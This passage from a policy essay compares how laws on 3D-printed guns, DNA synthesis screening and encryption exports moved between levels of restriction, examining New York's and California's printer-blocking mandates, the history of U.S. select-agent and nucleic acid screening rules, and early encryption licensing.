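Maine's and Colorado's laws are at level 1 because they apply to the gun or to the person who prints it. Washington's and New Jersey's are at level 2, and Virginia's is at level 3 because it covers unfinished parts. New Jersey's change widened its law substantially without raising its level, since a person can now break the law with a file that never leaves a laptop.

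The broader proposals mostly failed. Washington and Colorado considered bills resembling California's printer mandate, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, but the laws they passed restrict makers and files and put no duty on printer companies. A 2023 federal bill to ban online distribution of gun files did not pass. Neither did a New York bill from the same year, described in *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, that would have required background checks for buyers of some printers. That bill came close to level 5 because it would have made access to the machine depend on official approval.

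Minnesota's legislature also let a bill die in May that would have banned ghost guns, limited gun printing and prohibited distributing design files. In the same session, it passed the nudification act with one dissenting vote. Both bills raised similar questions about software and free speech, so their different outcomes probably have more to do with the politics of guns. Legislators from both parties will vote to restrict fake nudes, but most states that restrict printed guns are run by Democrats.

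### New York's printer rule

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on May 27, 2026, as Part C of a budget bill, the New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C* (2026). The first half of Part C covers guns and files. It bans knowingly giving gun-making code to anyone who lacks both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license. It also bans possessing such code with intent to make an illegal gun or distribute the code unlawfully. Both offenses are misdemeanors, and they took effect in late August. A sender has a defense if they reasonably believed the recipient would not misuse the code, which should protect some journalists and researchers.

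The second half prohibits anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state without "blocking technology." The statute defines this as hardware or software that can ensure the printer starts a job only after a detection algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or illegal gun part. The algorithm must therefore clear every file, even one for a chess piece, and a file it cannot assess presumably does not print.

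The definition of a printer is also broad, covering any machine that cuts or carves an object from a digital design, including computer-controlled mills in factories and school workshops. Only buyers who hold both gun licenses can get an unblocked machine, and they first need written approval from the attorney general.

An algorithm needs examples of what to look for, so the law lets the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services build a library of gun files, including scans of guns the police have seized. Printer companies, software vendors and other experts may use the library under safeguards against leaks. The state may therefore hold a large collection of files that it forbids most residents to share.

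The ban on unblocked printers cannot start until several other things have happened:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies convene a group of experts | 90 days | August 2026 |
| Experts recommend standards | 1 year | August 2027 |
| The division issues rules | 9 months | May 2028 |
| The sales ban begins | 1 year after the rules | May 2029 |

If the experts conclude that the technology is not feasible, the division need not issue any rules until the experts change their minds. Lieb therefore gave the starting date as 2029 "or later". This safeguard is stronger than it may look, because the legislature set no date for the ban to begin regardless of the experts' findings.

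Once the ban applies, the attorney general can sue to stop unlawful sales and recover money for buyers, and anyone harmed by a violation can also sue. News reports also mention a fine of $5,000 per product, but the text makes it doubtful that most printer companies could owe it. The fine applies to a "gun industry member", a term that comes from a 2021 law on gun companies and covers businesses that deal in guns, ammunition, parts, accessories and now gun-making code. It is charged for each "qualified product", and the definition of that term lists guns, ammunition, components and such code but does not mention printers. The drafters borrowed an existing penalty and apparently did not adapt it to the companies the new rule mainly concerns.

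Gun groups have sued over Part C, but not over printers. Vielkind (2026), in *Gun groups sue over NY law*, reported in August that the National Rifle Association and others were challenging a separate provision on pistols that people can easily convert into machine guns. A company that sued over the printer rule now would struggle to show injury, since the rule does not yet require it to do anything.

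### California waits for a standard

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's bill, AB 2047, in February 2026, with Everytown's support. The original version required the state's Department of Justice to certify detection algorithms and publish a list of approved printers, and required manufacturers to attest that every model contained a certified algorithm. Selling a printer not on the list would have been illegal from March 2029. It would have been a crime for an owner to disable a printer's blocking software to make guns, or for anyone to sell or distribute modified versions of an approved printer. EFF objected that this would effectively criminalize open-source firmware, the freely modifiable software that many hobbyists use to run their printers.

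The legislature removed most of these provisions. It first cut the certification of algorithms, and an amendment limited the crime of distributing modified printers to people who intended to help others make guns unlawfully. Senators then removed both crimes, and in August they dropped the fixed timetable and the mandatory attestations. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text and the earlier versions. Under the final text, the bill has no effect until ASTM International, a private standards body, issues a standard for blocking 3D printers from making guns. The standard must also show that the technology is feasible.

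The department must start checking whether ASTM has published a standard by July 1, 2027, and then check every quarter. If it finds one, it has up to two years to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that. A standard found at the first check could delay the ban until mid-2030, and one found at the last required check, in July 2029, could delay it until mid-2032. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

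The Assembly approved the early version 58 to 19 in May and the far weaker final version 60 to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), so the concessions barely changed the vote. They may have mattered more for getting the governor's signature, which came on September 26, or for addressing the technical objections.

In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, an article for a 3D printing news site, Kerry Stevenson (2026) concluded that the law was "effectively neutered", arguing that reliable detection is impossible and that ASTM will never issue a standard for it. That prediction may prove right, but a standard could specify a test and a tolerable error rate rather than require perfect detection. California's department may also add requirements that ASTM left out and borrow from standards another state has adopted, so the work of New York's experts could end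 up in California's rules once an ASTM standard exists.

California's law requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing regulates only selling printers, offering them for sale or transferring them for payment. An owner can keep using an unblocked printer or give it to a friend, but selling it secondhand after the ban begins would be unlawful unless the department creates an exception. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, reported that existing machines are exempt. This is true for people who keep them, but the statute has no specific exemption for old printers. It does exempt printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry.

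### The wall hanger and the gun part

Supporters of blocking say much of the technology already exists. Software can compare an object's shape and dimensions with those in a library. An employee of Physna, which sells such software, told the Associated Press that the method was "mature" and ready for this use. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph.

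Detecting gun parts differs from identifying flowers with an app because people may disguise the parts, and errors matter more. Rory Mir of EFF gave the Associated Press the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that might resemble a part for converting a pistol into a machine gun. Some ordinary pipes also look like gun parts. The algorithm has to infer an object's purpose from its shape, and it must have some similarity threshold above which it blocks printing.

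Suppose printers in a state receive a million jobs a month, and 100 of them are gun parts. All figures in this example are invented. With a high threshold, the algorithm blocks only close matches. It stops 60 of the gun parts and blocks one harmless job in a thousand. With a low threshold, it stops 95 gun parts but blocks one harmless job in fifty.

| Threshold | Gun parts stopped | Gun parts missed | Harmless jobs blocked | Share of blocked jobs that are gun parts |
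|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |

Because gun parts are so rare, almost everything the algorithm blocks is harmless under either setting. Lowering the threshold stops 35 more gun parts but also blocks about 19,000 more harmless objects, or more than 500 for each additional part. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Many people would accept it if the owner of a blocked wall hanger could get it cleared in a minute, but a small manufacturer who could not print a replacement part for three days would not. Neither statute provides a way to appeal a blocked job, though regulators could add one.

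The technology would also miss more guns over time, because people can change their designs until the files pass. Stevenson expects them to make weapons look like hand drills. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold, which would block more real drills. Others would use an older machine or buy a printer in another state. A determined gunmaker would probably get around the block, so the technology would mostly stop people who are curious, impulsive or not very skilled. That group may still be large, and it probably includes many of the teenagers who worry gun control groups.

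### "At the source"

Bauer-Kahan said that AB 2047 stops weapons "at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). The Council of Europe's drafters had used the same phrase to justify their offense covering hacking tools. The argument is stronger for guns than for most products because many other gun laws, such as background checks, waiting periods and serial numbers, depend on sales through licensed dealers, which people who print guns bypass.

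Police recoveries show that the problem is real. American police sent about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities for tracing in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb. States Newsroom counts about 92,700 over those seven years and links them to 1,692 homicide-related offenses. In *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), Everytown lists recent California cases, including one in which investigators found two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. Police also believe the gun used to kill the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 was probably printed.

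These figures do not count printed guns separately. The federal count includes guns built from kits, and part of the rise may reflect police forces learning to report such weapons. In California, recoveries of ghost guns from crimes fell by 17 percent in 2025 and have fallen by 37 percent since 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The fall could mean that the rules on kits were working and that the state had less need for a printer mandate. It could also hide a rise in printed guns, which Everytown's supporters describe. When Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026) cited an Everytown study of recoveries in twenty cities as evidence that printed guns were becoming a serious threat.

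EFF objects mainly to how print blocking would affect people who don't print guns. *Tell Your Representative to Stand with Creators* calls it "simply unfeasible" and a threat to competition, free expression and privacy. If a printer sends each file to an online service for checking, companies and artists have to share unreleased products and unfinished work with that service. Manufacturers might also use the mandate to justify printers that accept only their own software, much as Lexmark once tried to make its printers accept only its own toner cartridges.

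The 3D printing industry is more divided than EFF. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, although its chairman, Bill Decker, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work" and called it a political statement. A trade body can reasonably prefer a mandate that waits for expert approval to one that takes effect without it. Adafruit, an electronics company, argued that printers follow instructions without understanding what they are making. David Tobin, who runs a popular 3D printing channel and led much of the opposition in California, said that the guns were already illegal and that the state should enforce its existing laws.

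Supporters could answer Tobin that those laws are hard to enforce in people's homes. Decker's objection is more damaging, because a mandate that fails to stop gunmakers burdens lawful users without any benefit. Both statutes partly address this by requiring feasibility, but they leave open how much protection a technology must provide to count as feasible, which will determine what the laws do in practice.

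### Did the earlier laws cause the later ones?

| Year | Law or action | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Undetectable Firearms Act | 1 | In force |
| 2013 | State Department demand over files | 2 | Settled in 2018; Commerce Department now licenses online posting |
| 2018 | New Jersey law on printing guns and distributing files | 2 | In force; Supreme Court petition pending |
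| 2019 | New York ban on 3D-printed guns | 1 | In force |
| 2022 | Federal rule on kits | 3 | Upheld in 2025 |
| 2026 | Maine and Colorado laws | 1 | Enacted |
| 2026 | Washington law; New Jersey ban on possessing files | 2 | Enacted |
| 2026 | Virginia law, including unfinished parts | 3 | Enacted |
| 2026 | New York offenses on files | 2 | In force since August |
| 2026 | New York rule on printers | 4 | Enacted; sales ban expected in 2029 at the earliest |
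| 2026 | California rule on printers | 4 | Enacted; waiting for an ASTM standard |

New York went from level 1 to level 4 in seven years, if we count enactments. California took an intermediate step with a 2025 law that prohibited people from knowingly helping others make guns unlawfully, including with a 3D printer, and put new duties on sellers of gun-making machines, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulations*. Those machines are dedicated tools, so the law was at level 3. The state passed its rule on printers in general a year later.

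The texts show some of the signs we would expect from a slippery slope. AB 2047 takes its definitions of a printer and of gun-making code from the state's existing civil law on gun files, and New York's rule relies on terms in the state's penal law. Supporters openly described the printer rules as a way to make earlier laws effective. An Everytown volunteer said that California could not let technology "create a new way around" its gun laws, which is almost purely the enforcement-need argument.

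A common cause could also explain much of this. The number of 3D printers worldwide grew from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, by Decker's estimate, and the price of a basic one fell to a few hundred dollars. New York and California also define blocking technology in almost the same words, although their existing gun laws differ. Hochul announced her proposal in January and Bauer-Kahan introduced hers in February, before either could have learned from the other's success. Such similar wording and timing usually come from a campaign that offers the same model to several legislatures, and Everytown backed both bills.

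By June, seventeen states had restricted printed guns, and evasion of these narrow laws could have justified broader ones. Only two of those states, New York and California, have passed a printer mandate, and no state without a narrow law has passed one. The weak slippery-slope claim predicts this pattern, but it would look the same if voters who favor strict gun laws had supported both kinds of law. In July, Rory Mir (2026) warned in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* that other states might copy New York's rules before they took effect. California passed its own mandate within seven weeks, after weakening it so much that it may never apply to any printer.

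## Did bioweapons law move from weapons to DNA orders and synthesizers?

In November 2026 the White House adopted a rule for DNA synthesizers that resembles New York's rule for 3D printers. A synthesizer builds strands of DNA from a digital sequence, and the rule says it must not run a job until approved screening software has cleared it. The rule applies only to researchers and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding. American law on biological weapons began by targeting the weapons themselves, with a 1989 act that punished people for making or keeping them.

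As with guns, a ban on the weapon itself counts as level 1. But pathogens have important lawful users, because researchers often need them to develop vaccines and treatments.

### From the weapon to the pathogen

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members, including the United States, to stop anyone on their territory from making biological weapons. Congress carried out that duty with the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which made it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or keep a pathogen or toxin for use as a weapon. Prosecutors had to prove that purpose, which is hard to do before an attack.

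In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail order from a culture collection in Maryland. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud in placing the order, and he got probation. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, now known as select agents, and to control their transfer. Laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a select agent, but not if they only kept one.

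In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people, and investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax. Within weeks, Congress made it a crime to possess a type or quantity of pathogen that no peaceful purpose justifies. The same law barred some people, including convicted felons, from having select agents. A 2002 law required every laboratory with select agents to register and the people who handle them to pass a background check.

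For pathogens, the law went from level 1 to level 5 (licensing) in thirteen years. The enforcement-need route fits the 1996 step well, since the Harris case had exposed a gap in the 1989 act. It fits the 2002 law less well, because after the anthrax letters Congress would probably have demanded registration even without the 1989 act.

### Mail-order DNA

Registration works best if anyone who wants a pathogen has to get it from a laboratory that already has it. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from commercially available DNA, without starting from a live virus. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history by RAND Corporation researchers Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), the result did not surprise specialists. But it drew attention to the companies that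 sell DNA.

Synthetic DNA is a general tool that laboratories order online for work on medicines and crops. Its sellers are a point where governments can control access, as pharmacies are for the cold medicines used to make methamphetamine.

Congress first approached the problem with another criminal law, which in December 2004 made acquiring, engineering or synthesizing the smallpox virus without authorization punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law's definition of the virus included any derivative with more than 85 percent of its gene sequence, which arguably covered the much milder virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they might unwittingly abet a felony by filling an order. They were also publicly embarrassed in June 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped design the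 piece to pose as little hazard as possible.

That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common checks and lobby for sensible regulation. They considered the 2004 act ill-conceived. A level 1 law had thus helped bring about checks on a general tool, although the companies adopted the checks themselves. At least one, Blue Heron Biotech, had begun testing screening software after the anthrax letters.

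The select-agent rules gave DNA synthesis companies another reason to screen orders. For some listed viruses, the rules cover the complete genome as well as the virus, so a company that sells such a genome to an unauthorized customer can be liable. No law required the companies to screen orders, but screening was the obvious way to avoid an unauthorized sale.

### What a DNA company checks

HHS published its first guidance on screening DNA synthesis orders in October 2010, drawing on protocols that companies had already written. The guidance had no legal force. It recommended that companies check the sequence and the customer, follow up if either raised a concern, and keep records.

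The sequence check uses software to compare the order with databases of known organisms. Under the 2010 guidance, an order needed attention if it matched a select agent more closely than anything else. Companies also checked foreign customers' orders against the list of pathogens under export control. In the customer check, the company identifies the buyer and looks for warning signs, such as a stated use that does not fit the buyer's job. In the follow-up, an employee asks what the DNA is for and who will use it. If the answers do not resolve the concern, the company can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

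Most orders that match a listed pathogen come from people studying it. When a university team developing a vaccine orders a gene from a listed virus, the company confirms that the team exists and works on that virus, ships the gene and files the record.

HHS borrowed much of this from existing law. It took the lists from the select-agent rules and export controls. It advised companies to keep records for eight years because prosecutors have eight years to charge someone with possessing a pathogen without a peaceful purpose.

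The revised guidance of October 2023 was still voluntary but much broader. It covered RNA as well as DNA, shorter pieces, and harmful sequences from organisms not on any list. It also made recommendations to resellers, research institutions, individual users and the makers of synthesizers.

### Why it stayed voluntary

In December 2006, a federal advisory board on biosecurity had recommended going further. It wanted the government to make common screening standards mandatory and to require recipients of federal money to buy from companies that met them. The purchasing requirement took eighteen years to become policy, and Congress has still not made the screening standards mandatory.

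At first, the main obstacle to a legal duty to refuse orders for dangerous DNA was scientific. Experts disagreed about which sequences were dangerous, and a 2010 National Academies study found that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Without a definition, companies would have found the duty hard to obey. HHS could fall back on the select-agent list, but if it had gone further, companies would have had to restrict the DNA of some organisms even though anyone could legally ship the organisms themselves alive.

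Officials also preferred guidance because it needed no new regulator, and a working group of federal agencies convened in 2007 thought it would be easier to update than a statute. The voluntary system then seemed to work, and in 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, found that compliance was pervasive. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites a 2017 estimate that members of the industry's main consortium had about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. The association treats the remaining 20 percent as unscreened, though some companies outside the consortium may also screen.

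Confidence fell in January 2018, when Canadian scientists reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The White House began reviewing the guidance that year, but the review lapsed until August 2020. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified companies up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it after the state's technology council objected to a patchwork of state laws. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2023 and 2024, but none became law.

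### Conditions on federal money

Screening first became a requirement through conditions on federal research grants, which the government can set without a new statute. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence, partly out of concern that AI could help people design dangerous organisms. The order told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write rules on buying synthetic DNA, which OSTP published in April 2024 and revised in September. Federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA and synthesizers only from companies that declared that they screened. OSTP predicted in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that other research funders might adopt the requirements too.

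Such a condition affects most American customers for synthetic DNA, because roughly three-quarters of them have federal funding, according to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But the framework relied on the companies to vouch for their own compliance. Two agencies were supposed to develop technical standards and ways of testing the companies, and Epstein and colleagues found that neither had finished when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

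The framework was due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed his own order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it. OSTP missed the August 3 deadline. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health followed the 2024 rules, while some other organizations stopped preparing for them. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

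OSTP missed another of the order's deadlines by more than ten months. It had 120 days to replace the policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, but the new policy is dated July 20, 2026, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026). The order also allowed 180 days for a strategy on risky research that receives no federal funding, according to a PolicyRisk summary. A year after that deadline, privately funded laboratories were still not required to buy from companies that screen.

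The November policy is much stricter than the 2024 framework. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers (CITI Program, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements are being phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

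That schedule depends on NIST, which has much to build and no assured funding. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, raised this problem in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying a *Science* article. He still considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

### The synthesizer in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer fits on a laboratory counter and prints DNA on the spot. Its manufacturer sells the machine once and may never learn what the owner prints, so checks on DNA orders do not cover that DNA. If these machines replace mail order, DNA suppliers will no longer be a chokepoint, much as home printing made companies that sell gun kits less important.

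Regulators can require the manufacturer to check who is buying a synthesizer, as the 2024 framework did for machines bought with federal money. They can also require the machine to check each job. Several commenters on HHS's 2022 draft pointed out that checking the buyer would not help once a machine changed hands. The November policy adds the check on each job and allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

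DNA is in one respect easier to screen than 3D prints, because a long sequence usually identifies the organism it came from, whereas a gun part and a wall hanger can have similar shapes. Regulators also already have lists of dangerous pathogens. With either technology, a lawful user's working machine may stop until outside software approves the job. The DNA policy applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many older ones are already in use, and the government only encourages manufacturers to take them back.

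Synthesizers were already under some control. The Commerce Department requires export licenses for machines that can make DNA longer than about 1,500 base pairs, and a group of allied countries controls them too. These controls are at level 5 and apply to shipments abroad, so they don't affect an American laboratory buying a machine from an American company.

### S. 3741

On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced a bill that would extend screening to the whole American market, whether or not the customer has federal funding. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "covered provider" as anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, or who produces and sells machines for making it. The definition includes companies that resell the machines and foreign companies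 with American customers.

The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Covered providers would have to screen orders against an official list of dangerous sequences and verify that their customers are legitimate. They would also report suspicious orders to a shared system for finding connections between orders at different companies.

Under the bill, auditors would review past orders and test companies at random intervals by posing as suspicious customers. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. These checks address a common complaint about the earlier rules. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, called regulation without audits "simply a voluntary guideline wearing a government-issued name tag."

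The attorney general could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. The bill contains no criminal penalties.

By mid-November 2026 the bill had not passed. The Senate had referred it to the Commerce Committee, and a House bill with similar aims, H.R. 10197, introduced on August 31, had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress enacts them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative seems to expect them to lapse, since it asked the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

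### Britain and the European Union

Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published its own guidance in October 2024. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) resembles the American guidance of 2023, with a few differences, such as a request that customers update their details every 18 months. It describes its contents as "baseline expectations". Britain has not made compliance a condition of research funding, so its rules were weaker in late 2026 than the American ones. The ministry has commissioned a study of how companies are implementing the guidance.

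The EU skipped this stage. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders and customers. The act would also cover benchtop synthesizers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that national authorities would audit the companies and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $400 million, that would be up to $20 million, compared with $750,000 under the Senate bill. The proposal is still in the EU's legislative process, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

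### Companies that want the rule

Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, which all sell synthetic DNA or work with it on a large scale, endorsed the Senate bill, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Their support for a broader rule contrasts with the view of opponents of misuse laws, who usually see the industry as the victim of such rules.

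They have a commercial reason. Software can check sequences cheaply, but people have to follow up on the orders it flags, and their wages don't fall with the price of DNA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company fills 10,000 orders at $100 each and its software flags 100 of them. If an expert spends two hours on each at $75 an hour, the follow-up costs $15,000, or 1.5 percent of sales. If the price of DNA then halves, the same work costs 3 percent of sales. A rival that doesn't screen can charge 3 percent less and will also attract customers who dislike answering questions, but it loses both advantages if screening is mandatory.

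Competition of this kind nearly weakened the industry's standards in 2009. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper check that left out the human experts. They withdrew the plan within a few months, after critics called it less effective than the screening many companies already did.

Commercial motives also give some reason for suspicion. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Senate bill in February for setting standards that many leading American companies had already implemented. A mandate would therefore cost those companies little and their smaller rivals more. Mehta and Hopkins, who favor a mandate, acknowledge that it could entrench the incumbents. Aclid, which also endorsed the bill, sells screening services and would gain customers. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that uniform standards would instead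 prevent such capture by incumbents. Two nonprofit projects, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, offer free screening software that helps small companies with the sequence check, though those companies would still have to pay for the follow-up.

### Is it worth the cost?

Hovde and colleagues, two of whom work for an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening, cite a British estimate that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The figure apparently comes from a December 2025 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The centre presented the study to the science ministry the following month, according to a minister's answer in the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

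An estimate of this kind multiplies the chance of a biological attack by the damage it would do and by the share of the risk that screening removes, then divides the result by the cost of screening. Suppose screening costs £10 million a year and removes 35 percent of a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of an attack that would do £100 billion of damage. The expected benefit is £35 million a year, or £3.50 per pound spent. If the risk is instead 1 in 10,000, the benefit is 35 pence per pound, and screening costs more than it saves. Nobody can tell from experience which risk is right, because there is no series of past attacks with synthetic DNA to count. If everything else in the British estimate is correct, screening pays for itself as long as the true risk is at least two-sevenths of the assumed one.

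Hovde and colleagues expect broadly similar results in the United States, but costs and existing levels of screening differ between the two countries. A separate study, RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, has the same weakness about risk but is more useful for comparing policies. It estimates annual gains of €193 million from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from conditions on EU funding and €4.6 billion from a mandate, which would avoid about €6 in losses for every €1 spent. The gains rise faster than coverage because each additional company that screens also leaves a malicious buyer with fewer alternative suppliers. This supports extending the American rules to private customers, if the risk is large enough to justify screening at all.

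After the 2010 guidance, skeptical biologists argued that practical laboratory skill, which people cannot get from a published sequence, was still a major barrier to misuse. Gronvall supported the guidance but thought the government should resist calls for stricter oversight. In 2021, however, she testified in favor of Maryland's mandatory screening bill. She still describes screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

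Delay is a more ordinary problem. An order that matches a listed pathogen waits while someone reviews it, and researchers who study dangerous diseases place such orders all the time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomed the November policy, expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. The Senate bill would let companies offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with good records, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. New companies and independent researchers have no record, so they would probably wait longest. In 2010, commenters asked HHS to give customers a way to appeal a refused order. HHS declined, saying that companies may already refuse orders for many reasons, but that argument is weaker when the refusal results from a federal rule.

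A DNA order can also reveal a customer's unpublished research. SecureDNA encrypts both the order and the database before comparing them, so the comparison reveals little beyond whether there is a match. The Senate bill calls for "privacy-preserving" submissions and exempts customer information from public records requests. This protects customers from competitors and journalists but not from the government, which is meant to receive reports of suspicious orders. Companies have long found it awkward to report their own customers.

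### Slippage or a separate system?

| Year | Law or policy | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act | 1 | In force |
| 1996 | Controls on transferring select agents | 5, for pathogens | Replaced by the broader 2002 rules |
| 2001 | Ban on possession without a peaceful purpose; some people barred from select agents | 5, for pathogens | In force |
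| 2002 | Registration of laboratories that possess select agents | 5, for pathogens | In force |
| 2004 | Ban on making the smallpox virus without authorization | 1 | In force |
| 2010, 2023 | HHS screening guidance | None (voluntary) | 2023 version gives way as the 2026 policy takes effect |
| 2024 | Framework for federally funded buyers | 4 | Replaced in November 2026 |
| 2024 | British screening guidance | None (voluntary) | In use |
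| 2025 | EU Biotech Act | 4 | Proposed |
| 2026 | National policy for federally funded buyers | 4 | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
| 2026 | S. 3741 | 4 | Not passed by mid-November |

There are clear signs that the select-agent rules made it easier to introduce screening of DNA orders. When HHS issued its first guidance to DNA companies in 2010, it had a list of dangerous organisms to give them only because Congress had ordered one after the Harris case, and HHS did not think at the time that anyone could compile a better one. Without the select-agent rules, the guidance would have come later or been vaguer.

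There is much less evidence that screening grew out of the ban on weapons. Its supporters seldom complain that the 1989 act failed or that prosecutors lost cases. The Senate bill's opening statement instead mentions increasingly sophisticated and accessible gene synthesis and gaps in federal oversight. Screening drew new attention after laboratory demonstrations and, later, the coronavirus pandemic and advances in AI. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022, although their count includes letters and reports. The EU and New Zealand, whose criminal laws differ from America's, have also proposed mandates. New technology is therefore a more likely cause of screening rules than the criminal law. Punishment is also a poor substitute for prevention when one offender could start a pandemic, so governments had reason to build a preventive system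 however well the criminal law worked.

Screening is best described as a system that officials built separately from the criminal law, though they drew partly on that law. Within that system, however, there was something like a slippery slope. Companies began screening voluntarily, the government turned their practice into guidance, and it then made the guidance a condition of funding. Companies that had accepted the cost of screening began asking Congress to impose it on their rivals. This is Volokh's political-power route, except that a voluntary standard created the lobby rather than a narrow law. The change does not show up on the five levels because the checks remained the same kind of safeguard and only became harder to refuse.

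The Senate bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a comprehensive biosecurity strategy, and it would require OSTP to report on what new legal powers that strategy would need.

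## Why did encryption controls go the other way?

Rules on 3D printers and DNA synthesizers have tightened in recent years, but American rules on encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, started at level 5 (licensing) and then loosened. Before 1983, every company exporting an encryption product needed an individual license from the State Department, which classed the product as a munition. By the end of 2000, a company could sell almost any encryption product to almost any private customer abroad.

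Encryption controls grew out of American intelligence agencies' wish to keep reading foreign messages, not out of a law against the criminal use of encryption. Governments and armies had long been the main users of ciphers. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, found that licensing served two purposes. It slowed the spread of strong encryption, and it gave officials an early look at new products and some influence over their design.

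### What an exporter had to do

The munitions list covered practically any hardware or software that could keep information secret. An exporter had to apply for a license from the State Department, which could take as long as it needed and refuse on general grounds of national interest. The exporter could not challenge a refusal in court. An exporter that got a license had to write limits on use and resale into its contract with the foreign customer.

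Companies therefore tried to have their products moved to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreigners could already buy an equivalent elsewhere. From 1992, a mass-market program qualified for the move if it used one of two approved encryption methods with a 40-bit key. To prove this, the company encrypted a test message with a key supplied by the State Department and sent back the result.

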